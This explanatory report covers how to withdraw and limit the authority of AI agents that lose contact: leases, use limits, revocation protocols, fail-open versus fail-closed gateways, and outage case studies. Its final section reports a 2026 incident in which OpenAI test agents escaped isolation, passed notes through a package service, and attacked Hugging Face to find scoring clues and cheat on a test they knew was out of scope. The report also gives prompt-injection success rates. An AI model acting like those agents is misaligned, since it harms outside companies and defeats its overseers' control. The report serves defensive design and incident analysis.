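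Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, the company approves the four-way-stop rule for the whole region instead of having its agents confirm it one intersection at a time. This should help with the overload, but it will help less if the mobile network fails first, because a car that can't recognise a blackout by itself has to receive the mark.

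San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stoppages so it can judge the plans. The exercises could include an order to clear an area. City officials expect driverless cars to obey electronic boundaries that emergency services draw around a scene, under a state law called AB 1777. A car that has lost its link won't receive that boundary, so its onboard plan has to include getting out of the way of an emergency vehicle.

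## How long should a permission last when it cannot be renewed or withdrawn?

A driverless car that can't receive a new boundary also can't receive a message withdrawing a permission. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how withdrawals spread through a network of gateways and points out that no protocol can notify an unreachable gateway of a change.

Whoever issues a permission has to decide in advance how long it should last without contact. A permission that lasts a day lets the system keep working through most outages, but it also lets a thief who has taken over the system keep using it. Shortening it to ten seconds leaves the thief little time, but then even a brief radio fault stops the work. Short permissions are also harder to use for long tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity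 standards body, warns that an agent's task may outlast the credentials it started with.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed them for shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy went out of date when another workstation changed the file. The server therefore gave each workstation a lease on its copy. Before allowing a change, the server asked the leaseholders for consent. If one didn't answer, the server waited for that lease to expire, so a disconnected workstation could delay the others only briefly. In the paper's analysis, a term of about ten seconds was efficient.

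The same method works for permissions. To withdraw one, the issuing server only has to stop renewing it. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not machines that break the protocol. A hijacked agent could ignore the expiry, so a gateway should check it.

Suppose the document agent works in a branch office with its own gateway, which renews the agent's lease from a server at head office. Let *L* be the length of the lease, *i* the time between renewals, *ε* the largest clock error and *r* the number of actions per second. Then

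actions possible after withdrawal = *r*(*L* + *ε*)

longest outage without a stop = just under *L* − *i*.

With a 60-second lease, 2 seconds of clock error and 5 actions a second, an agent can carry out at most 5 × 62 = 310 more actions after its permission is withdrawn. This happens if the withdrawal comes just after a renewal and the link fails immediately. If the gateway renews the lease every 20 seconds, an honest agent has at least 40 seconds left when the link fails, even if that happens just before a renewal. It can keep working through any outage of up to nearly 40 seconds, provided that the gateway retries about every second.

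| Lease | Renewal every | Outages it can ride out | Actions possible after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2 seconds | Under 4 seconds | 40 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | Under 40 seconds | 310 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | Under 10 minutes | 4,510 |
| 3 hours | 1 hour | Under 2 hours | 54,010 |

More frequent renewal lets the agent keep working through longer outages, up to nearly 55 seconds for a 60-second lease renewed every 5 seconds. It also lets the server stop the agent sooner while the link works, by refusing the next renewal and canceling the rest of the lease. With renewals every 20 seconds, this limits the agent to about 100 actions after withdrawal. If the link is down, the limit is still 310 actions.

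After 62 seconds, head office can be sure that the lease has run out, even if it has heard nothing from the branch. It can then give the job to another agent without the risk that both will do it.

Clock error is dangerous when the gateway's clock runs slow, because the gateway then honours the lease for too long. The gateway can avoid most of the error by measuring the time elapsed since it requested the renewal, instead of comparing an expiry time with the time of day. A clock that drifts by six seconds in two days drifts by only about two thousandths of a second in a minute. Measuring elapsed time doesn't help if an attacker controls the gateway and can stop its clock.

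### Heartbeats and limits on use

A heartbeat-renewed credential is a lease that a regular signal renews. The server might send a signed heartbeat every 20 seconds, and the gateway might accept the credential only within 60 seconds of the latest one. The server withdraws the credential by no longer sending heartbeats.

Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose the document agent sends its own heartbeats to a summary agent. When the server stops sending heartbeats, the document agent's credential still works for another 60 seconds. If the document agent sends its last heartbeat at the end of that minute, the summary agent can continue for almost two minutes after the withdrawal, and a third agent in the chain for almost three. Since delegation should only narrow a permission, the summary agent's credential should expire no later than the document agent's.

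A time limit also allows a faster agent to take more actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares an agent's cached permission to the copies of data that a computer's processors keep, since both can become out of date. It calculates the possible damage as the agent's speed multiplied by its credential's lifetime, and proposes limiting the number of uses rather than the time. With a limit of 20 uses, the document agent could take at most 20 actions after its permission was withdrawn, however long the outage lasted.

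At five actions a second, though, an honest agent would use up its 20 uses in four seconds. A limit on uses suits slow work with serious consequences. An agent that sends three emails an hour could work offline for more than six hours on 20 uses. A six-hour lease would also cover that, but it would let a hijacked agent send 108,000 emails, at five a second. The server can combine the two limits, so that the permission ends after 20 uses or six hours, whichever comes first.

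The gateway has to count the uses, since an agent could reset its own count. If a permission allows 20 uses and two gateways can't reach each other, each may allow all 20, so the server should give each gateway 10.

Copies of the agent cause the same problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a ledger outside the agents that divides the remaining budget between the copies. With this ledger, restoring an old version of the agent from a backup doesn't restore the budget already spent.

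In the design, if a copy was offline when the company withdrew its parent's permission, the withdrawal takes effect at the copy's next action that needs a check against the ledger. If the component that checks actions can't get current information, it refuses the action or sets it aside. This works only if the copy doesn't control the check. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* quotes the OpenID Foundation as calling withdrawal across chains of offline delegation "largely unsolved".

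### A withdrawal that arrives but changes nothing

Even with a working link, a withdrawal may stop short of the place where it matters. Liu, Yu and Zhang separate its progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts to refuse the withdrawn permission.
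6. During a set period afterwards, no forbidden action takes effect.

They tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 rented computers. Two receivers each passed withdrawals on to four gateways, and the researchers blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every withdrawal, so the issuer had no sign of trouble. In all 30 rounds, the four blocked gateways let through every call that reached them, 112 of the 225 in total. Each call wrote a file or a database entry. The result was the same on a second set of computers. Once the researchers unblocked the path, no calls got through.

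The share of nearly half depends on how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it does not measure how often such faults happen. In another test, an agent running on an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose its own next steps after the withdrawal. Its later calls made 145 changes to files or databases when the path was blocked, while the gateways refused all 31 later calls when delivery was normal.

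Before reporting a withdrawal as complete, a company therefore needs confirmation from every gateway and a separate check that nothing forbidden happened afterwards. A short lease at each gateway would provide a backstop, because cached permissions would expire even if the withdrawal message never arrived.

### Why stopping an agent does not end its authority

Surapani and colleagues argue that withdrawing an agent's authority is harder than collecting a departing employee's badge and removing their access to a list of accounts, partly because many more events should trigger it. Besides the end of a task, they list a changed prompt or model, a removed tool, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and unusual patterns of calls. They recommend marking the agent as suspended or retired instead of deleting it, which would destroy records that an auditor may need.

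Suppose that in the morning the document agent schedules an email for five o'clock, delegates work on a file to a summary agent that has its own credential, and places an order that a printing firm's system accepts. At noon, the company cancels the document agent's task, revokes its credential and confirms that the program has stopped. The email, the summary agent's work and the printing order can all still go ahead without the document agent.

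*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reviews the usual signs that an agent has stopped and explains why each is inadequate.

| What the company can see | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledged the cancellation | The work finishes anyway, because common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request |
| The program has ended | Scheduled jobs, queued messages and other agents carry on |
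| The server has revoked the credential | Credentials made from it still work, as do requests that a service has already accepted |
| A service has nothing pending | A message to it is still on its way from another service |

Zhou and Zhang add that information can also outlast the permission. An agent that has lost access to a file may still have a saved copy of what it read, and if it doesn't know whether an action succeeded, a retry may carry out the action twice.

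### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang's remedy, published in September 2026, is a protocol for checking that one original permission can no longer cause anything new. They call that permission a root because other credentials and jobs derive from it. "Quiescence" means that no new action can take effect under the root, even if parts of the system are still running. The protocol would work as follows for the document agent.

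1. **Retire the root.** The company's permission ledger gives each root a version number. When the company withdraws the permission, the ledger retires version 1, and from then on nobody can issue or delegate anything under it. At the same moment, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent between them. Credentials issued earlier still exist, and services may still accept them.
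2. **Place a barrier at each service.** The mail server, the file server and the printing firm each start to refuse any action that relies on version 1. The barriers can't all go up at the same instant, so some actions may get through first. Each service must provide a signed receipt for every such action, showing that it accepted the action before its barrier.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message that passes work between services has its own identifier. The protocol matches each one sent with a final record that the receiving service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
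4. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a statement of what it found, and a verifier compares the statements.

The third step is necessary because two accurate reports can both miss a job that is still active. A scheduling service may report that it has nothing waiting just after it sends a job to the mail server, and the mail server may report the same just before the job arrives. The protocol compares identifiers instead of totals because one lost message and one extra message would leave the totals equal.

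The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every service has its barrier and every earlier job and message is accounted for. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something still live, such as the email scheduled for five o'clock. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent".

These resemble Zhao's three audit verdicts. If a service can neither list its pending jobs nor install a barrier, the only sound verdict is "indeterminate", by the same reasoning as in Zhao's lemma.

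The same verdict applies to a computer that has lost its link, and that verdict could stand forever if the computer's permission has no expiry date. A lease, which is a permission with an expiry date, lets the company reach a conclusion even if the computer never reconnects. An expired lease can count as evidence that the permission has ended, but only if the clock is trustworthy, its maximum error is known, and the check also covers work derived from the lease.

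The researchers tested a small implementation on 17 cases. The most informative cases involved an action that the agent had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it.

- When the test program only cancelled the task, the late action still took effect in both runs.
- When it retired the root but placed no barrier, the action took effect in the single run.
- When it did both, the service refused the action in both runs. It also refused in two further cases, one after a restart and one in which a program had loaded the old permissions before the withdrawal.

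All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separate checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered and given new hashes. But the researchers wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker, and the actions were harmless entries in a local file, with no outside service involved. The tests show that the barrier caused the difference in results in this program, but they don't show that real mail servers or suppliers could provide what the protocol needs.

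The mathematical proof is broader, but it assumes that the list of services is complete and that every action passes through one of them. If an agent had an unlisted web browser, the protocol wouldn't cover what it did there, and neither would a gateway's log. The protocol also can't undo actions. If the printing firm had accepted the order before its barrier went up, the company would still receive the brochures, even though the verdict could still be "quiescent".

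### Withdrawing one delegation among several

The summary agent may also work for the company's billing agent, and that work should continue if the document agent's delegation to the summary agent ends. Many systems can't make this distinction. They cut off the summary agent and everything below it, or they cut off only the agents that one organisation can see.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. They draw the delegations as arrows that start from a trusted root. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid arrows leads to it from a root. Write *G* for the whole diagram and *e* for the withdrawn arrow. Then

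agents that lose authority = agents reachable in *G*, minus agents still reachable in *G* without *e*.

Suppose the company is the root and delegates to the document agent and the billing agent. Both delegate to the summary agent, which delegates to a translation agent at another firm. If the document agent withdraws its delegation, the summary and translation agents keep their authority, because they still have it through the billing agent. A system that cut off the whole branch would wrongly stop both. If there were no billing agent, both should lose authority after the withdrawal, but a system that checked only inside the company would miss the translation agent.

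When two agents withdraw permission at the same time, the program must remove both arrows before it looks for remaining paths. Suppose the document agent and the billing agent both withdraw. Neither withdrawal alone would remove any agent, because the other path would remain. A program that calculated the two separately and added the results would therefore leave the summary agent running with no valid source of authority.

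Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisations. VERA kept all 320 shared agents that a branch-wide cut would have stopped even though they still had a valid source. The researchers chose the workflows, so these figures don't show how common sharing is in companies.

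VERA's rule fits only permissions for which any one source is enough. If a payment needs approval from both the document agent and the billing agent, losing either approval should end the permission. The rule is also wrong for an agent that an attacker has taken over, which should lose its authority from every source. And VERA doesn't address withdrawals that arrive late or not at all. Its result is exact only for the withdrawals a service has received, so a disconnected gateway can treat a permission as valid after it has been withdrawn.

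The summary agent may still have an unfinished job from the document agent when the permission for that job ends, even if its path through the billing agent survives. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets the job continue only if a new decision authorises exactly the same remaining work under the billing agent's permission. Otherwise, the summary agent could use its billing permission to finish any job whose own permission had ended.

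### When outsiders still rely on the agent

Even a complete technical withdrawal may leave the company legally bound. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which the company can end, from its apparent (or ostensible) authority, on which an outsider may rely. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the withdrawal.

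Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man had presented someone as his agent and later became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The court still held him bound to a trader who had no notice of the change. Blycha and colleagues apply this principle to software. If the company withdraws the document agent's authority at noon and the agent orders brochures at 12:05, the printing firm may be entitled to payment if nobody has told it about the withdrawal.

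They propose sending each withdrawal to the other party's system, which then refuses the agent's requests. The contract between the parties can state that a recorded withdrawal counts as notice and specify who bears losses in the meantime. For people outside any such contract, the effect of a recorded withdrawal would depend on legislation. A short lease should also help if the printing firm can see the expiry date, because the firm will find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on an expired credential.

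An auditor also needs to know whether the 310 actions that the document agent could carry out after withdrawal were violations. If the withdrawal takes effect when head office issues it, all 310 are violations, even though neither the agent nor the gateway could have known about it. If it takes effect only when the gateway receives it or the lease expires, all of them are permitted. The policy has to specify which rule applies before anyone reads the logs. The records then need the times of the last renewal, the withdrawal and its arrival at each gateway. They should also identify the lease under which each action took place.

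### Generous or tight?

The argument for letting an agent act for longer while offline is that outages are much more common than withdrawals. Suppose the branch office loses its link ten times a month, nine times for under 40 seconds and once for just under ten minutes. A 60-second lease renewed every 20 seconds will stop the agent only once a month. To avoid that stop, the company needs a 15-minute lease, which raises the number of actions the agent could take after a withdrawal from 310 to 4,510. If the agent only sorts files into folders and someone can undo this with one command, the longer lease is the better choice.

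Short leases also make every system depend on the server that renews them. If that server fails, all agents with 60-second leases stop within about a minute, much as hundreds of Waymo cars waited for answers at once. A longer lease gives engineers time to repair the server.

The argument for tight authority is strongest when the agent acts quickly, when nobody can undo its actions, or when an attacker may have caused the outage. Someone who steals a drone can jam its link to block the message that would withdraw its permission. If the permission has no expiry date, jamming can keep it valid indefinitely, whereas with a lease the thief gains only the remaining term. However, short leases make it easier to stop a legitimate system, because an attacker needs to jam its link for only a minute.

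The company can set a separate limit for each kind of action, based on how much harm misuse would cause and how much harm stopping would cause. The limits for the two examples might look like this.

| Permission | Possible limit without contact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone returns by the approved route and lands | Until it has landed | Losing this permission in the air would leave it with no authorised way to stop |
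| Drone continues its survey | The current pass over the field | The operator can repeat the rest another day |
| Agent reads the case folder | One working day | It can do useful work, and reading alone sends nothing out |
| Agent emails the law firm | Three emails or one hour | Nobody can recall an email |
| Agent deletes files | None | Deletion can wait, and may be impossible to undo |

The reading limit is safe only while the other limits hold. If the agent can send what it reads through an unguarded browser, it could leak information throughout a day of offline reading. It would be a mistake to put the drone's permission to land in the same lease as the survey, because the drone would lose permission to land as well as to take pictures when that lease expired.

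## Should an action go ahead when the permission check cannot be reached?

A lease lets a gateway rely on a permission it received earlier, but some actions also require the gateway to ask a server whether the policy still allows them, get a person's approval, or save a record first. If no reply comes, a fail-open gateway allows the action and a fail-closed gateway blocks it.

### What each choice costs

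The best argument for failing open is that most outages are accidents and most actions are legitimate. Suppose the document agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, of which the policy server would refuse 10, and the server is unreachable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If outages come at random, about ten actions a month fall within one. About once every eight years, a fail-open gateway would let through an action that the server would have refused. A fail-closed gateway would block that action, but it would also hold up 999 legitimate ones in the same period. If many systems with fail-closed gateways share the server, an outage would stop them all at once.

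That calculation assumes that outages are unrelated to what the agent is about to do. An attacker who can overload the server will do so when a forbidden action is ready, and a fail-open gateway will then allow it. If the gateway fails closed, the same attacker can stop the agent from working but can't gain any permission.

Let *q* be the chance that an action proposed during an outage is one the server would refuse, *H* the harm if such an action goes ahead, and *D* the harm from delaying a legitimate one. Going ahead costs *qH* on average and waiting costs (1 − *q*)*D*, so going ahead is better if

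*H* / *D* < (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If *q* is one in a thousand, failing open is better unless a wrong action does at least 999 times as much harm as a delay. If attackers cause so many of the outages that *q* rises to a half, failing open is better only when a wrong action does less harm than a delay. A company can estimate *q* from past outages, but that estimate may be too low once an attacker learns that the gateway fails open.

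### Google's outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in one checking program disrupted Google Cloud, which many companies use to run their services. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI, Shopify and Mailchimp among those affected. Ventrata, another affected customer, reproduced Google's incident report explaining what went wrong in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

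The program, Service Control, checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within limits such as the customer's quota.

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, such a change entered the policy database with some fields blank. The database copied it around the world within seconds.
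3. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed. It kept crashing in every region.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the faulty part everywhere, using a switch Google had built in as a precaution. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read from. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt, plus a random extra time, so that they don't all try again together. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the company's first public report by about an hour, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud.

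Google reported that API requests returned errors because Service Control, the program that had to approve them, had crashed. It didn't suggest that anyone had chosen to block requests when the check failed. Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that "if a corresponding check fails, Service Control can still serve API requests". It also promised better testing so that its programs handle errors correctly and "if need be fail open".

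Neither promise specifies which checks should fail open. The case for letting a quota check fail open is strong, since the worst result is probably that some customers use more than their share for a few hours. But if the check on who may read a customer's files failed open, strangers could read them. Isolating the parts would let Google decide separately whether each should fail open.

A Google failure the following year shows when blocking is better. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February 2026 caused certain requests to disrupt the safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The system apparently failed closed, although Google doesn't describe it that way. If Gemini had answered without the filter, anyone who discovered which requests disrupted the filter could have turned it off for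 everybody.

### When the policy server or the approver doesn't answer

If the policy server is unreachable, the gateway can apply its last copy of the policy until the lease runs out. Whoever issued the permission also set that time limit, so this isn't failing open. An old copy isn't enough if the rule depends on facts that may have changed, such as whether a software release still has no open review comments.

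The gateway also has to distinguish a refusal from a timeout. It should end the request after a refusal but retry after a timeout, with the backoff that Service Control lacked. The log should record which one occurred, or an auditor may mistake a network fault for an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions.

A person's approval usually can't be stored for later use in the same way, because it covers particular actions. Muruaga's gateway decides whether an action needs approval by calculating

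impact = *w₁* × irreversibility + *w₂* × blast radius + *w₃* × data sensitivity,

where the three quantities run from 0 to 1 and the company chooses the weights. An action that scores above a threshold needs an approval, which works only once and only in that session. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, an external email rated 1, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.82 and needs approval. Reading the same material, rated 0, 0.1 and 0.6, scores 0.21 and doesn't.

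Muruaga's usefulness tests give a rough idea of how much an absent approver reduces task completion. The model completed 5.3 percentage points fewer tasks without an approver than with a simulated one. The difference was 8.8 points for banking tasks and 3.5 for tasks in Slack.

Silence should never count as approval. A rule such as "approved unless somebody objects within ten minutes" fails open, and an attacker can exploit it by waiting until the approver is asleep. The gateway can instead hold the request, ask a deputy, and cancel the request if nobody answers within a set time, since an email written on Monday may be out of date by Thursday. The agent can work on something else while it waits.

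### When the log store fails

Muruaga's gateway and Zhou's CATP both refuse to act if they can't save a record first. A full version of this design has four steps:

1. The gateway sends the proposed action and its decision to the log store.
2. It waits for confirmation that the store has saved them.
3. It carries out the action.
4. It adds the outcome to the log.

If the gateway logs an email before sending it and crashes in between, the log contains an email that may never have been sent, and the auditor can check the mail server. If the gateway sent the email first and crashed before logging it, the log could have no record of it, and the auditor wouldn't know to check. The drawback of logging first is that the agent has to stop working when the log store fails, even if its permission is beyond doubt.

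NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards also known as SP 800-53, largely leaves this choice to each organisation. Its control AU-5, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert named people or roles within a set time when logging fails, and to take any further action it has chosen. Examples of that action include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and stopping the production of records, so an organisation can comply with AU-5 while its system keeps running without a log.

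An optional addition, AU-5(4), is stricter. According to myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, it requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a mode with limited functions, unless there is another way to log. The organisation still decides which failures trigger this. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, its recommended starting sets of controls, all include AU-5, but none includes AU-5(4). According to a requirement for VPN equipment on STIG Viewer (2019), the reason for stopping is that nobody could later trace what happened on a system that kept running. The requirement also accepts partial shutdown where a complete stop would do too much damage to the organisation's work.

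These responses leave an auditor with very different evidence.

| Response to a logging failure | What keeps running | Claims that become undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest records | Everything | Those about the overwritten period |
| Stop recording | Everything | Those about the time since the failure |
| Limited functions | Low-risk actions | Those about the low-risk actions |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | None, if the shutdown really stopped everything |
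| Switch to another log | Everything | None, if the second log is complete and out of the agent's reach |

For a branch office, the second log could be a disk that only the gateway can write to. The disk needs enough space, and the gateway should limit how fast one agent can add records. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could fill the disk with harmless requests. It could then act unrecorded if the gateway fails open, or stop everyone else's work if the gateway fails closed.

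### A decision table

The harms *H* and *D* are hard to measure, so a company usually has to sort actions into rough classes. In the table below, a "current" permission is within the time limit its issuer set, and a "recent" one is within a much shorter limit.

| Can someone undo the action? | Harm if it is wrong | Harm if it waits | Last valid permission | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
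| Yes | Low | Low or high | Current | Allows and records it |
| No | Low | Low or high | Recent | Allows a small number |
| Yes | High | High | Recent | Allows it and alerts someone who can undo it |
| Yes or no | High | Low | Any age | Holds it |
| No | High | High | Any age | Allows only a fallback that a person approved beforehand |
| Yes or no | Low or high | Low or high | Expired | Blocks it, apart from such a fallback |

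The drone's approved landing is a fallback of this kind.

Drafting is the easiest case for the document agent, because anyone can delete a draft. Nobody can undo reading a file or sending the law firm a short message about an appointment, but neither is likely to do much harm while the agent's other limits hold. An attachment could contain a confidential draft, and policy P-7 requires a person to approve the attachment. The time limits are those suggested earlier for an agent without contact.

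| Action | Policy server unreachable | Approver unreachable | Log store unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the case folder | Allow for one working day | Allow, since it needs no approval | Allow if the gateway can log to its own disk |
| Draft an email | Allow for one working day | Allow, since it needs no approval | Allow if the gateway can log to its own disk |
| Send the law firm an email without an attachment | Allow up to three within an hour | Allow, since it needs no approval | Hold |
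| Send an email with an attachment | Hold, unless a valid grant for it already exists | Hold, unless a valid grant for it already exists | Hold |

When contact returns, the gateway should check every held email against the current policy, because the company may have changed law firms during the outage.

### A telescope that steps down in stages

Blocking some actions and allowing others is a simple form of reduced service. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four levels, which the team began deploying in April 2026 on a solar telescope at Ganyu, China. A language model chooses what to observe, using reports from three other agents that assess image quality, clouds and possible solar flares.

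| Level | Solar telescope | A possible equivalent for the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote model makes the decisions, and the agents add advice to their data | The remote model reads, drafts and sends within its grant |
| 1 | The agents supply plain data summaries, and a smaller local model is meant to decide | A local model reads and drafts but can't send |
| 2 | The older rule-based control program takes over | A fixed program sorts incoming letters |
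| 3 | People operate the telescope | Staff do the work |

A monitoring program regularly tests whether the remote model responds. After three failed tests in a row, each with a five-second time limit, the system drops to level 1, and the whole switch takes less than a minute. If the local model fails too, the system drops to level 2. The system logs the time of every switch, so an auditor could work out which level was in force when it took a particular action.

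One successful call to the remote model restores level 0, which is a weak rule for an unreliable link. If only one call in four gets through, there is a 42% chance that the next three all fail and the system steps down again. Requiring several successes in a row would avoid most of this switching. The monitor also tests only whether the model responds, so a model that gives poor answers promptly remains in control.

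Other safeguards don't depend on the model. The older control program checks each command against physical limits, and the telescope's subsystems check values such as exposure time. Electrical and mechanical limits provide further protection. These checks can stop a command that would damage the telescope, but they can't detect when it is observing the wrong target.

The local model is the least tested part. The station lacked the hardware to run it, so Tong and colleagues haven't compared it with the remote one. Yet they plan to run the finished system with no outside connection, which would mean using this model for routine decisions instead of as a fallback. Most of their other tests replayed archived observations, all from this one telescope, and they didn't test extreme weather. The rule-based program at level 2 has a much better record, with two and a half years of operation.

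### A weaker model with the same permissions

Replacing a model with a smaller one doesn't change the agent's permissions unless somebody arranges for it. The local model normally gets the same credentials and scope at the gateway, even though the company may have granted them because the stronger model performed well in tests.

Models can differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. Muruaga cites a test, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which attackers made all 13 leading models follow planted instructions at least some of the time. Over 272,000 attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. If a company approved its agent with the most resistant model and fell back to the least resistant, each attack would be 17 times as likely to succeed. The test covered only leading models, so a small local one could be even less resistant.

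An attacker who has planted instructions in a file could also trigger the fallback by blocking the connection to the remote model, leaving the weaker model to read the file. The telescope's fixed limits would work equally well against commands from either model, because an impossible exposure time is easy to recognise. Harmful actions are harder for the document agent's gateway to detect, since a harmful email to a permitted address may look just like a legitimate one.

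The company can treat the local fallback model as a separate agent that receives work by delegation. Muruaga's rule for combining scopes would then limit it to delegated permissions that somebody has also approved for it. If nobody has tested it on sending email, its scope shouldn't include sending, and the gateway will hold its drafts until the stronger model or a person can review them. Each log entry should name the model that proposed the action, because "doc-agent, version 2.4.1" could otherwise refer to either model.

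## What did the records show when AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

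The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope.

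Once people had read these records, they could easily prove that the agents had exceeded their authority. Connecting the records with the attack took longer, and judging whether the records were complete was even harder.

### Two companies, each with part of the evidence

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, with help from a language model that sorts its security events. The main attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, when the company shut the agents out. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. The company said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody was alerted that quickly that weekend.

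By then Hugging Face had over 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know which model was behind them. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. That total is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face was "able to recover". Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs the agents had left in a computing environment they used for the attack, then compared them with its own platform logs.

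OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody there had connected them with Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert flagged agents' activity on OpenAI's internal systems. According to OpenAI, that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigation led to an outside storage account containing Hugging Face credentials.

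On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matching details linked the two investigations on the day the companies compared them. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had been detecting related behaviour for weeks. The agents couldn't contact each other directly, but they could all reach a service that supplied software packages and used it to leave one another notes.

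| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no action that stopped the behaviour |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account | Took the service offline, replaced it and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
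| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity involving account permissions | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the report says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why it mattered when they dealt with the crash.

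OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what to look for, and the METR review did not cover OpenAI's remedies.

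An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the people who investigated on 27 June let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring. On-call teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, which would make the process fail-closed.

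### How complete were the transcripts?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could ask for data but couldn't themselves search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for known steps of the intrusion. Such a search can miss unknown activity. The package service had kept the agents' messages separately from the transcripts, which unintentionally provided a second record. The investigators took a random sample of these messages and looked for the agent that had written each one.

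In an initial search, only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack could be traced to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

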